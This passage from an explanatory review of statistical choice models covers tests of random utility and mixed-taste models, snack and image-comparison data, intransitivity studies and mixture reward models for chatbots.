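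The test statistic is the distance from the observed shares to the nearest point in the set of permitted shares, multiplied by the square root of the number of people. It is zero if the observed shares are inside the set. The critical value depends on how far outside the set the shares would fall by chance if the null hypothesis were true.

The distribution of the statistic depends on where the true probabilities are. If they are well inside the set, the statistic is almost always zero in a large sample. On a flat face, it is zero half the time, and the 5% critical value is 1.64 standard errors. At a right-angled corner where two faces meet, chance can push the shares past either face or both. If the noise in the two directions is independent and equally large, the critical value there is 2.06, and an analyst who used 1.64 would reject a true hypothesis about 11% of the time. With four or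 more options, the limits for different triples meet in edges and corners.

The ordinary bootstrap resamples people and recalculates the distance each time. Its resamples are centred on the observed shares, which typically differ from the true probabilities by about one standard error. Near a corner, that error is enough to make the resamples reflect the wrong part of the boundary. A larger sample doesn't help, because the resampling noise and the error in the observed shares shrink at the same rate. *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* (Fang and Santos, 2014) proves that, when estimates are approximately normal, the bootstrap is reliable for a function of them only if the function has no kink at the true value.

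Si's solution is the numerical delta method, which works as follows:

1. Resample people with all their answers, recalculate the shares, and multiply the change in the shares by √N, where N is the number of people.
2. Multiply the result by a small step ε and add it to the observed shares.
3. Calculate how much this changes the distance to the set, and divide by ε.
4. Repeat many times, and use the value that 5% of the results exceed as the critical value.

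The method is the ordinary bootstrap with a larger step. The bootstrap's step is 1/√N, while this method uses one such as N<sup>−1/3</sup>, which also shrinks as the sample grows. For 500 people, N<sup>−1/3</sup> is 2.8 times as large as 1/√N. The larger step makes the moves large compared with the error in the observed shares, so they reach the faces near the true probabilities.

Hong and Li (2018), in *The numerical delta method*, proved that the error rate is correct in large samples, whatever the true values are, for certain functions that are convex and never change faster than a fixed rate. The distance to a convex set has both properties. Because of convexity, a finite step size tends to make the critical value too high rather than too low.

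Si's simulation, described earlier, in which each person answered ten questions about three options, started from the Condorcet cycle, which lies exactly on the limit for mixed one-score choosers. People's choice probabilities varied around the average with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows how often the test rejected when each of the three probabilities was a given amount beyond the limit:

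| Amount beyond the limit | 100 people | 200 people | 500 people | 500 people who repeat their first answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4% | 4.8% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 21% | 37% | 26% |
| 0.02 | 32% | 50% | 83% | 65% |
| 0.04 | 76% | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| 0.08 | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even 100 people make about 333 choices on each pair in this design. With 31 independent choices per pair, as many as in the snack experiment, power would be about 11% at 0.02 beyond the limit, 21% at 0.04 and 55% at 0.08.

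### Seventeen snacks

In *Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times*, Clithero (2018) asked whether response times help predict choices in a related task. Each of the 31 subjects saw 136 pairs of snacks and chose which snack in each pair they would rather eat at the end of the experiment, for a total of 4,216 choices.

Si compared the pooled shares with each model for all 680 sets of three snacks. The shares violated the one-score model in 41.8% of the sets, moderate utility in 10.7%, weak utility in 4.0%, and the mixed one-score model in none. Si concludes that differences in taste alone can explain all the violations.

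The percentages for single agents include violations due to chance. In the KitKat example, 26 of the 31 subjects chose KitKat over M&M's, 18 chose M&M's over fruit snacks, and 19 chose KitKat over fruit snacks. If three of the 18 had chosen fruit snacks instead, fruit snacks would have ranked second and M&M's third. KitKat's 84% would then have been a win by the best snack over the worst, as the one-score model requires. Si acknowledges that nobody has yet developed a test of individual transitivity that has a reliable error rate in these settings.

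Another triple has a majority cycle, in which M&M's beat fruit snacks, fruit snacks beat Reese's, and Reese's beat M&M's, each by 18 choices to 13. Three equal groups with the rankings of the Condorcet cycle would produce these shares if each person chose their preferred snack about 74% of the time. But coin tosses would produce a majority cycle in a quarter of triples, so this one may also be due to chance.

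The absence of violations for the mixed model is less surprising than it looks. All subjects answered every pair, so p<sub>12</sub> + p<sub>23</sub> + p<sub>31</sub> is an average over subjects. A subject whose three choices fit a ranking contributes 1 or 2, and one who chooses in a cycle contributes 0 or 3. The average can exceed 2 only if the subjects who contribute 3 outnumber those who contribute 1. A population that rarely chooses in cycles will therefore pass whether or not its members find some pairs hard to compare.

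Si also found no violations in the 2,380 sets of four snacks or the 6,188 sets of five. This adds no evidence, because with up to five options the mixed model imposes only the limits for triples, which every triple had already satisfied.

Still, the result implies that extreme cases of difficulty are rare among these snacks, though milder ones could easily have gone unnoticed. If all the subjects had, for example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 on some triple and chose independently, the observed sum would exceed 2 about 96% of the time.

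The yes-no task described earlier, in which subjects compared each snack with a reference candy bar ten times, gives more direct evidence that tastes differ. Fifteen subjects consistently ranked one of fruit snacks and M&M's above the bar and the other below it, seven always preferred both to the bar, four never preferred either, and five gave mixed answers.

Si used all 17 snacks to test whether the subjects agreed on which ones were better than the reference, while allowing them to differ in how consistently they chose. The likelihood-ratio statistic was 3,363, far above a cautious critical value of about 581. The test assumes that the ten answers are independent. If subjects had just repeated their first answer, the statistic would be about ten times too large, and a tenth of it is below 581. But memory is unlikely to explain all of their consistency.

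### Distorted photographs

In *PieAPP*, Prashnani, Cai and colleagues (2018) wanted to train a neural network to predict how different a distorted image looks from the original. They showed people a reference photograph and two versions of it, and asked which version was more similar to the reference. Si uses part of their data, which has 40 references with 15 distorted versions each. The distortions were randomly selected from 31 types, according to *Predictive Sampling for Efficient Pairwise Subjective Image Quality Assessment* (2023).

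Each reference has 16 versions, including the original, and 120 pairs, for a total of 4,800 pairs and 192,000 responses. Prashnani and colleagues modelled these judgments with a logistic curve and one error score per image, and Si tests whether one score is enough. Here a difference in taste means, for example, that one person is more sensitive to blur and another to noise.

Of the 22,400 triples, 29.8% violated the one-score model, 3.4% violated moderate utility and 0.9% violated weak utility, compared with 0.1% for the mixed one-score model. Si then split the responses in half, used the first half to find sets of images that violated the mixed model, and tested those sets on the second half. At the 5% level, the test rejected the mixed model for one set of three images, 13 sets of four and 66 sets of five.

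A single unusual triple could account for all 80 of these rejections, because any triple from the 16 versions belongs to 13 sets of four and 78 sets of five. That triple could be a false alarm, since a 5% test can produce up to one false rejection for every twenty sets tested.

But the test could also have missed real departures, because each half has only 20 responses per pair. If the true probabilities were 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the test would reject about 40% of the time, and a triple would be tested only if it first showed a violation in the other half.

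Another problem is that the data don't identify the respondents. Si shows that an analyst can treat each response as coming from a different person if nobody answers a pair twice and people's choice probabilities on different pairs are uncorrelated. Differences in taste make the second condition unlikely. For example, someone particularly sensitive to blur will tend not to choose a blurred image, whatever it is paired with. If the same people with consistent rankings answered all three pairs, the test would reject too rarely, like the BTL test in the earlier example.

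### How much each model permits

A model that allows almost any choice probabilities will fit almost any data, so Si calculated the volume of each model's set, which is the proportion of uniformly random choice probabilities consistent with the model.

| Model | Volume, three options | Snack triples that violate it | Image triples that violate it | Volume, five options | Snack sets of five that violate it | Image sets of five that violate it |
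|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-score agent | 25% | 41.8% | 29.8% | 0.002% | 99.0% | 92.6% |
| Moderate-utility agent | 50% | 10.7% | 3.4% | 0.5% | 57.7% | 24.6% |
| Weak-utility agent | 75% | 4.0% | 0.9% | 11.7% | 26.4% | 7.3% |
| Mixed one-score choosers | 67% | 0% | 0.1% | 4.8% | 0% | 0.7% |

The mixed-tastes model is more restrictive than weak utility, yet the data violate it less often. Si takes this as evidence that differences in taste explain the choices better than the difficulty of the comparisons does.

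Moderate utility is harder for mixed tastes to beat, because it allows a smaller set of choice shares. Reinhard Selten proposed scoring a model by the proportion of data sets that fit it minus the volume of its set. Moderate utility scores higher for triples, by 0.39 to 0.33 for snacks and 0.47 to 0.33 for images. Mixed tastes score higher for sets of five, by 0.95 to 0.42 for snacks and by a smaller margin, 0.94 to 0.75, for images. But moderate utility's set for five options is so small that sampling error alone can easily push the observed shares out of it, which lowers its score.

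Combining both explanations leaves little to test. For three options, a mixture of weak-utility choosers can produce about 96% of all possible probabilities.

### Hard comparisons that a mixture can imitate

Si proves that with up to five options, mixed moderate-utility choosers can produce exactly the same shares as mixed one-score choosers. Each moderate-utility chooser satisfies the limits for every triple, so their average does too. With up to five options, any shares that satisfy those limits could come from people with fixed rankings, who are in effect one-score choosers. Si's results for the snacks and images all use sets of three, four or five options, so they can't rule out comparison difficulty of the moderate-utility kind.

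The KitKat shares could even come from 31 people with identical tastes. With a logistic curve and scores of 3 for KitKat, 2 for M&M's and 0 for fruit snacks, the model produces the pooled shares exactly if the difficulty is 0.61 for the two chocolates, 6.1 for M&M's against fruit snacks and 6.5 for KitKat against fruit snacks. These difficulties behave like distances, and they make a choice between chocolate and fruit about ten times as hard as one between two chocolates. The yes-no answers make identical tastes implausible, but they don't rule out that people have different tastes and also all find chocolate and fruit hard to compare.

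The explanations have different implications for welfare. If everyone shares these scores, everyone is better off with KitKat, so the 39% who chose fruit snacks over it made a mistake, and their loss is the largest possible among the three snacks. If tastes differ, those people may like fruit snacks more.

He and Natenzon give a six-option example, closely related to the 3-fence described earlier, of choice shares that a single moderate-utility agent can produce but no mixture of fixed rankings can. A mixture of one-score choosers can't produce them either, because with six options it permits the same shares as random utility, so differences in taste couldn't explain the pattern. Tests on larger sets could therefore find evidence of moderate difficulty, but only if the choices showed such a pattern. Asking the same people to repeat their choices is a more direct way to separate the explanations.

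Experiments can also use questions with a right answer. In 1969 Amos Tversky and Edward Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles had the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which were equal in area. The inmates picked the larger one 85% of the time when the other rectangle had a similar shape but only 67% of the time when it had a different shape, and they split evenly between the two equal rectangles. These shares violate the one-score model and satisfy moderate utility.

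They also satisfy the limits for mixed one-score choosers, with a sum of 1.68. Anyone using Si's test would therefore attribute them to differences in taste as readily as the snack choices, even though the question had the same right answer for everyone. Differences in skill alone can't explain this, because people with the same scores and different curves still fit a one-score model when pooled. But the inmates could have had different biases. If some overestimated tall rectangles and others wide ones, their errors would have the same effect as different tastes.

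An experiment with lotteries by Alireza Soltani, Benedetto De Martino and Colin Camerer (2012) controls for tastes more directly. For each of 21 Caltech students, the researchers adjusted a risky and a safer lottery until the student was about equally likely to choose either. They then introduced a lottery that was clearly better than the safer one. Students chose it over the safer lottery 95% of the time, but over the risky one only 78% of the time. Students also chose the safer lottery over a clearly worse version of it 96% of the time, but chose the risky lottery over that same worse version only 67% of the time.

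If the adjustment had worked perfectly, each student would have given the original two lotteries the same score. Students whose choices depended only on these scores would then have picked the improved lottery equally often against both, however much they differed in their attitudes to risk. The gap between 95% and 78% is therefore good evidence that some pairs are harder to compare than others. Differences in taste could explain the gap only if the adjustment left many students with a clear preference between the original two lotteries.

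## Data that separate noise within people from differences between people

The lottery experiment could control for tastes because each student answered many questions. Larger data sets rarely have as many answers per person. Chatbot Arena's January 2024 data, for example, contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, as Aiyer and Shao point out in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026). What an analyst can learn about differences between people depends on whether the data link each person's answers and which questions each person answers.

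### What each kind of data can identify

Suppose half of a population has BTL scores of 4, 2 and 1 for three options, and the other half has the reverse, 1, 2 and 4. Pooled choices split evenly on every pair, because the two groups' probabilities always add up to 1. They would also split evenly if everyone tossed a coin, or if the groups had more extreme scores of 100, 10 and 1 and the reverse. One pairwise choice per anonymous person can't distinguish these populations, however many people take part. Other kinds of data can:

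| Population | Share on any pair | Shares of 1, 2 and 3 on the full menu | Chance that someone who chose 1 over 2 also chooses 2 over 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tosses a coin | 50% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 50% |
| Scores of 4, 2, 1 and the reverse | 50% | 36%, 29%, 36% | 56% |
| Scores of 100, 10, 1 and the reverse | 50% | 45%, 9%, 45% | 83% |

Asking the same person about 1 and 2 again works equally well here. The chance of a repeated answer is also 50%, 56% and 83%.

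Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove a more general version. In their model, each option has known features, and a person's log score for it is a weighted sum of those features. If half the people have one set of weights and the other half have the same weights with the signs reversed, choices between any two options split evenly, whatever the weights are.

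The same problem arises when the groups are unequal in size. If 70% of people have one set of weights and 30% have the opposite set, the share choosing each option in every pair is the same as if 40% had the first set and the other 60% tossed a coin. An analyst could mistake a minority with strong opposing tastes for a larger group that doesn't care.

One choice from three or more options per person is enough to identify the distribution of weights, according to a 2012 theorem by Jeremy Fox and co-authors that Chidambaram and colleagues restate. The theorem has several conditions:

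- Everyone follows Luce's formula, with log scores that are weighted sums of the features.
- The features vary continuously, over a range in which all of them can be at or near zero for every option.
- People's weights are unrelated to the features of the options they see.
- Extreme weights are rare enough for the averages of their powers to determine the distribution. The normal distribution, for example, satisfies this condition.

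A fixed list of options fails the second condition. In the earlier example with four options, two populations with different rankings had identical shares on every menu, so no number of single choices could distinguish them. *Active Learning for Non-Parametric Choice Models* (2022) shows that such ambiguities are likely even when the common rankings in a population are random, because these rankings usually outnumber the options.

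The proof by Chidambaram and colleagues covers only one pairwise choice per person, although they also write that any finite number is too few. As the table shows, a second choice already separates the populations in their proof. Recovering each individual's weights is much harder, because it requires that person's choice probabilities on at least as many different pairs as there are features, and estimating each probability takes many repeated answers.

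Collecting a full ranking from each person shows what proportion of people hold each ranking, which pairwise choice shares usually can't show. But one ranking per person doesn't show whether people would give the same ranking if asked again.

Repeating the same question measures persistence directly. Two different people disagree at least as often as one person's two answers differ, and Saravanan, Salla and Kota show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) that the gap between these rates measures lasting differences between people. In the population where half pick A with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.3, two different people disagree 48% of the time, and one person's two answers differ 30% of the time. The gap of 0.18 is twice the variance in choice probabilities between people, 0.09. The result requires each person's choice probability to stay constant and the repeated answers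 to be independent given that probability.

If people with no preference pick at random when a survey forces them to choose, an even split could come from two opposed camps, from people with weak and changeable preferences, or from people with none. Asking the same people repeatedly can identify the camps, but Saravanan and colleagues show that separating the other two explanations requires letting people decline to choose.

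Two answers per person may also be too few to rank options by average utility. If everyone follows BTL and log scores measure utility, the analyst needs the average of people's log-odds, which is not the same as the log-odds of the pooled share. Suppose a person chooses an option W times in d repetitions. Aiyer and Shao estimate the log-odds as

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/W) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − W)),

where a sum with no terms is zero. On average, the estimate equals the first d terms of the series

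ln(p/(1 − p)) = Σ<sub>k≥1</sub> [p<sup>k</sup> − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>]/k.

For someone who chooses the option 90% of the time, the true log-odds are 2.20. The estimate averages 0.80 with one answer, 1.72 with five and 2.16 with twenty. Recruiting more people can't remove this error, but the error shrinks exponentially with the number of answers per person. That number therefore has to grow only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility that the analyst wants to detect. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate. They assume that utilities lie within fixed limits, which rules out people who are certain to choose the same option every time.

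### Looking for inconsistent individuals

In the best-known experiment with repeated choices, Tversky (1969) looked for people whose preferences form a cycle. He used five gambles, arranged so that the prize rose as the chance of winning fell. Neighbouring gambles had similar chances of winning, so people might ignore the small difference and pick the larger prize. But when they compared the first gamble with the last, they might prefer the better chance.

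Eight students took part, out of 18 volunteers. Each chose 20 times from each of the ten pairs, with other questions in between to make it harder to remember earlier answers. Tversky tested weak stochastic transitivity for each student and concluded that some had intransitive preferences.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe two problems with this conclusion, the first of which is statistical. When majorities form a cycle, the closest transitive probabilities lie on the boundary of the hypothesis, so the usual chi-squared critical values don't apply. When Iverson and Falmagne (1985) reanalysed the data with the correct values, only one of Tversky's violations remained significant.

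A 2005 Bayesian reanalysis by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson again supported Tversky's conclusion. Regenwetter and colleagues object that the models it compared didn't include distributions over rankings.

The second problem is that a cycle in one person's majority choices doesn't mean that the person ever had cyclic preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a professor who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always wants to meet a student at the nearest of three places. Her choices over the three days produce the Condorcet cycle, but she has a consistent ranking each day.

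They therefore tested whether each person's choices fit a distribution over rankings. With five gambles, choice probabilities fit such a distribution exactly when they satisfy 20 triangle inequalities. They found no significant violation in Tversky's data. In a new experiment, they had 18 people choose 20 times from each pair of similar gambles. Across all the data they examined, violations were no more common than the false alarms expected from a 5% test.

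The data include 107 sets of pooled choices from earlier studies. Twelve of these fell outside the limits, four of them significantly. The pooled results are weaker evidence because in many of these studies the same people answered several pairs, which can make both this test and the BTL test reject too rarely.

The same test can distinguish unstable preferences from inconsistent ones. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied it to people with damage to a brain region involved in judging value, using 15 choices per pair. Their choices varied but were compatible with a distribution over rankings.

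Larger menus allow a stricter test, since random utility then requires the Block-Marschak polynomials to be nonnegative. In *Testing the Random Utility Hypothesis Directly*, McCausland, Davis-Stober and colleagues (2020) had each participant choose repeatedly from all 26 menus of two or more lotteries drawn from a set of five. For each person, they compared how well random utility and a model with unrestricted choice probabilities predicted the choices. The results favoured random utility for most participants but not all.

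### Are repeated choices independent?

These tests assume that each person's repeated choices are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, argues that this assumption is wrong and that totaling the choices for each pair across all repetitions hides the evidence that matters.

Two hypothetical people each choose between A and B, B and C, and A and C in 100 repetitions. The first ranks the options A, B, C in 33 repetitions, C, A, B in another 33, and B, C, A in the other 34. The second chooses A over B, B over C and C over A in 66 repetitions, and the reverse cycle in the other 34. Both choose A over B and B over C about 66% of the time, and A over C about 34% of the time. The totals satisfy the triangle inequality for both people, although the second never has a consistent ranking. To tell them apart, the analyst has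 to keep the three choices from each repetition together.

Birnbaum also found signs of drift in the 2011 experiment. If choices were independent draws from an unchanging distribution, any two repetitions by the same person should agree equally often on average. But for 15 of the 18 participants, repetitions agreed less the further apart they were. If agreement were equally likely to go up or down with distance, the probability of at least 15 of the 18 showing this pattern would be 0.4%.

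Birnbaum prefers a "true and error" model, in which each person has fixed preferences within a block of trials but makes independent errors. Suppose that a proportion p of people truly prefer the safer of two gambles, and that everyone errs with probability e. The probability of choosing the safer gamble twice is then

p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²,

and the probability of giving two different answers is 2e(1 − e), so changed answers reveal the error rate.

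Birnbaum and Gutierrez asked 327 people to choose twice from each of ten pairs of gambles. On one pair, 22% of people changed their answer, which implies an error rate of about 12%. Birnbaum's model estimates that 72% truly preferred the safer gamble in that pair, and it fitted all ten pairs. A model that treats the two answers as independent fitted badly on every pair, with a chi-squared statistic of at least 76.75 against a critical value of 6.63. The poor fit mostly reflects differences between people.

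Regenwetter and co-authors replied in *Parsimonious Testing of Transitive or Intransitive Preferences* (2011) that Birnbaum's method makes similar assumptions about whole blocks of answers. If the analyst divides the trials into the wrong blocks, intransitive preferences can look transitive. The method also needs much more data, because ten pairs have 1,024 possible patterns of answers and a person who completes 20 repetitions can show at most 20 of them.

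Both objections are reasonable, but the two sides largely agree that intransitivity is rare. Birnbaum finds very little evidence for the intransitivity that Tversky reported, and cites an estimate that only about 1% of people in the study with Gutierrez were truly intransitive. One possible exception is a participant in the 2011 experiment who chose C over B, D over C and E over D, but B over E, in 12 of 20 repetitions. If each choice were an independent draw from a mixture of rankings, this pattern would have a probability of at most 32% in each repetition. But such a cycle could have appeared in any of five sets of four gambles, so it may still be a coincidence.

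The 327 people's choices are also direct evidence that tastes differ. Among the 183 who changed their answer on at most one of the ten pairs, 77% showed the same ranking of the gambles and 9% exactly the opposite ranking.

### Measuring the two parts

Apesteguia and Ballester (2023), in *A Measure of Behavioral Heterogeneity*, measure variation as the chance that two people drawn at random make different choices from a random menu. (The same person can come up twice, in which case the choices are two separate draws.) On a single menu, this is

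1 − Σ p(a)²,

where p(a) is option a's pooled share and the sum covers all the options. For a pair it equals 2p(1 − p), twice the variance in the earlier table.

As with the variance, pooled shares give only the total, 1 − Σ p(a)², where p(a) is the pooled share of option a. With data on individuals, we can split this total into two parts. The part due to noise within people is the average over individuals of 1 − Σ p<sub>i</sub>(a)², where p<sub>i</sub>(a) is person i's probability of choosing a. The part due to differences between people is the average of Σ (p<sub>i</sub>(a) − p(a))².

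In Apesteguia and Ballester's example, one third of people choose x over y with probability 3/8 and the rest do so with probability 3/4, so the pooled share choosing x is 5/8. Two people drawn at random make different choices with probability 15/32. Of this, 13/32 is noise within people, the probability that one randomly drawn person chooses differently on two independent occasions. The remaining 2/32 is due to differences between people.

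The 327 people in Birnbaum's data answered each question twice. Birnbaum's counts imply that two choices drawn at random for the same pair would differ about 38% of the time, averaged over the ten pairs. About 57% of this variation comes from differences between people and 43% from noise within them. The share from differences between people ranges from 48% to 76% across the pairs.

The calculation can exaggerate lasting differences in taste. Anything that makes a person's two answers alike counts as a difference between people, including a passing mood or a memory of the first answer. Repeating the questions weeks later would help separate these from lasting tastes, but real changes of taste would then count as noise.

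### Groups or a continuous spread

Once the data link each person's answers, analysts can model different tastes in two main ways. The first divides the population into a few hidden groups, each with its own BTL scores. If group g makes up a proportion π<sub>g</sub> of the population, the probability of one person's answers is

Σ<sub>g</sub> π<sub>g</sub> × (the product of group g's BTL probabilities for those answers).

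Analysts often fit this model with the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm:

1. Start with a guess at the groups' sizes and scores.
2. Calculate the probability that each person belongs to each group, given their answers.
3. Refit each group's scores, weighting every person by that probability, and update the groups' sizes.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates settle.

In the polarised population, for example, 40% of people belong to the group that likes option 3 most. If someone chooses 3 over 2, the probability that they belong to this group rises to 87%. If they also choose 3 over 1, it rises to 99.8%.

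The algorithm can settle on a poor answer if the first guess is bad, and the analyst must either choose the number of groups or estimate it. *Modeling Preferences* (2023) uses rankings and ratings to estimate the number of groups, their sizes, and how closely their members agree. In data from a review panel, it found one dominant group and a single outlying reviewer who might otherwise have had too much influence on the decision.

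The second approach lets scores vary continuously from person to person, as in Böckenholt's model. These person-level random effects usually follow a normal distribution, which suits tastes that vary by degree. But that distribution has only one peak, so it describes two opposed camps badly.

Pairwise data may not show whether a model with distinct groups or one with continuous variation between people is better. Suppose that half of a population picks A with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. If everyone chooses twice, A gets 50% of the choices, and a person's two choices match 82% of the time. The same two figures result if people's log-odds of picking A are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of about 4.1.

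Even three answers per person wouldn't separate these two populations. With four answers, about 5% of people in the two-camp population would choose each option twice, compared with about 9% under the normal distribution, which puts more people near the middle. Answers about other pairs of options can provide further evidence, since members of the same camp should agree on those too.

Without such evidence, the choice between modeling distinct groups and modeling a continuous spread of tastes depends on the purpose. Groups are easier to interpret, and an analyst can examine how a policy would affect each one. But a continuous spread of tastes can look like several distinct groups, so a good fit with three groups doesn't prove that three kinds of people exist. Chidambaram and colleagues accept that preferences probably lie on a continuous spectrum but defend groups as a standard approximation.

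*Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) describes a third possibility, in which every user has separate scores. Each option has a few hidden features, and each user has their own way of turning them into a score. Because the features are the same for everyone, one user's comparisons can help estimate another user's scores.

Chatbot developers have begun to model hidden groups of users. Chidambaram and colleagues adapted the EM algorithm to train a separate language model for each group, and tested it on three types of simulated user, two of which had exactly opposite tastes. Each user made only one choice. When users chose between two phrases, the method predicted the two opposed types' choices with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When they chose from three, accuracy rose to 58.4% for both opposed types but fell slightly for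 the third type. Training on a large data set with every user's type known gave 76.0% and 77.3%, so the third phrase closed only a minority of the gap between the method and training with known types.

*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trains a mixture of BTL reward models, with mixture weights that depend on the prompt. Its two data sets contain ratings of responses on several qualities, such as clarity and humour. The paper turns each rating into a pairwise choice, so the choices between the same two responses often conflict. On one data set, a single reward model predicted 65.9% of choices correctly, a mixture with fixed weights 78.4%, and the full method 82.2%. On the other, the figures were 76.3%, 76.0% and 78.3%.

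The full method had an advantage because it used 50 extra examples per quality that described which quality mattered. Also, the conflicts came from judging the same responses by different standards, not from annotators with different tastes. The results show that a mixture can represent conflicting standards, but they are only weak evidence that it can discover unknown groups of people from anonymous choices.
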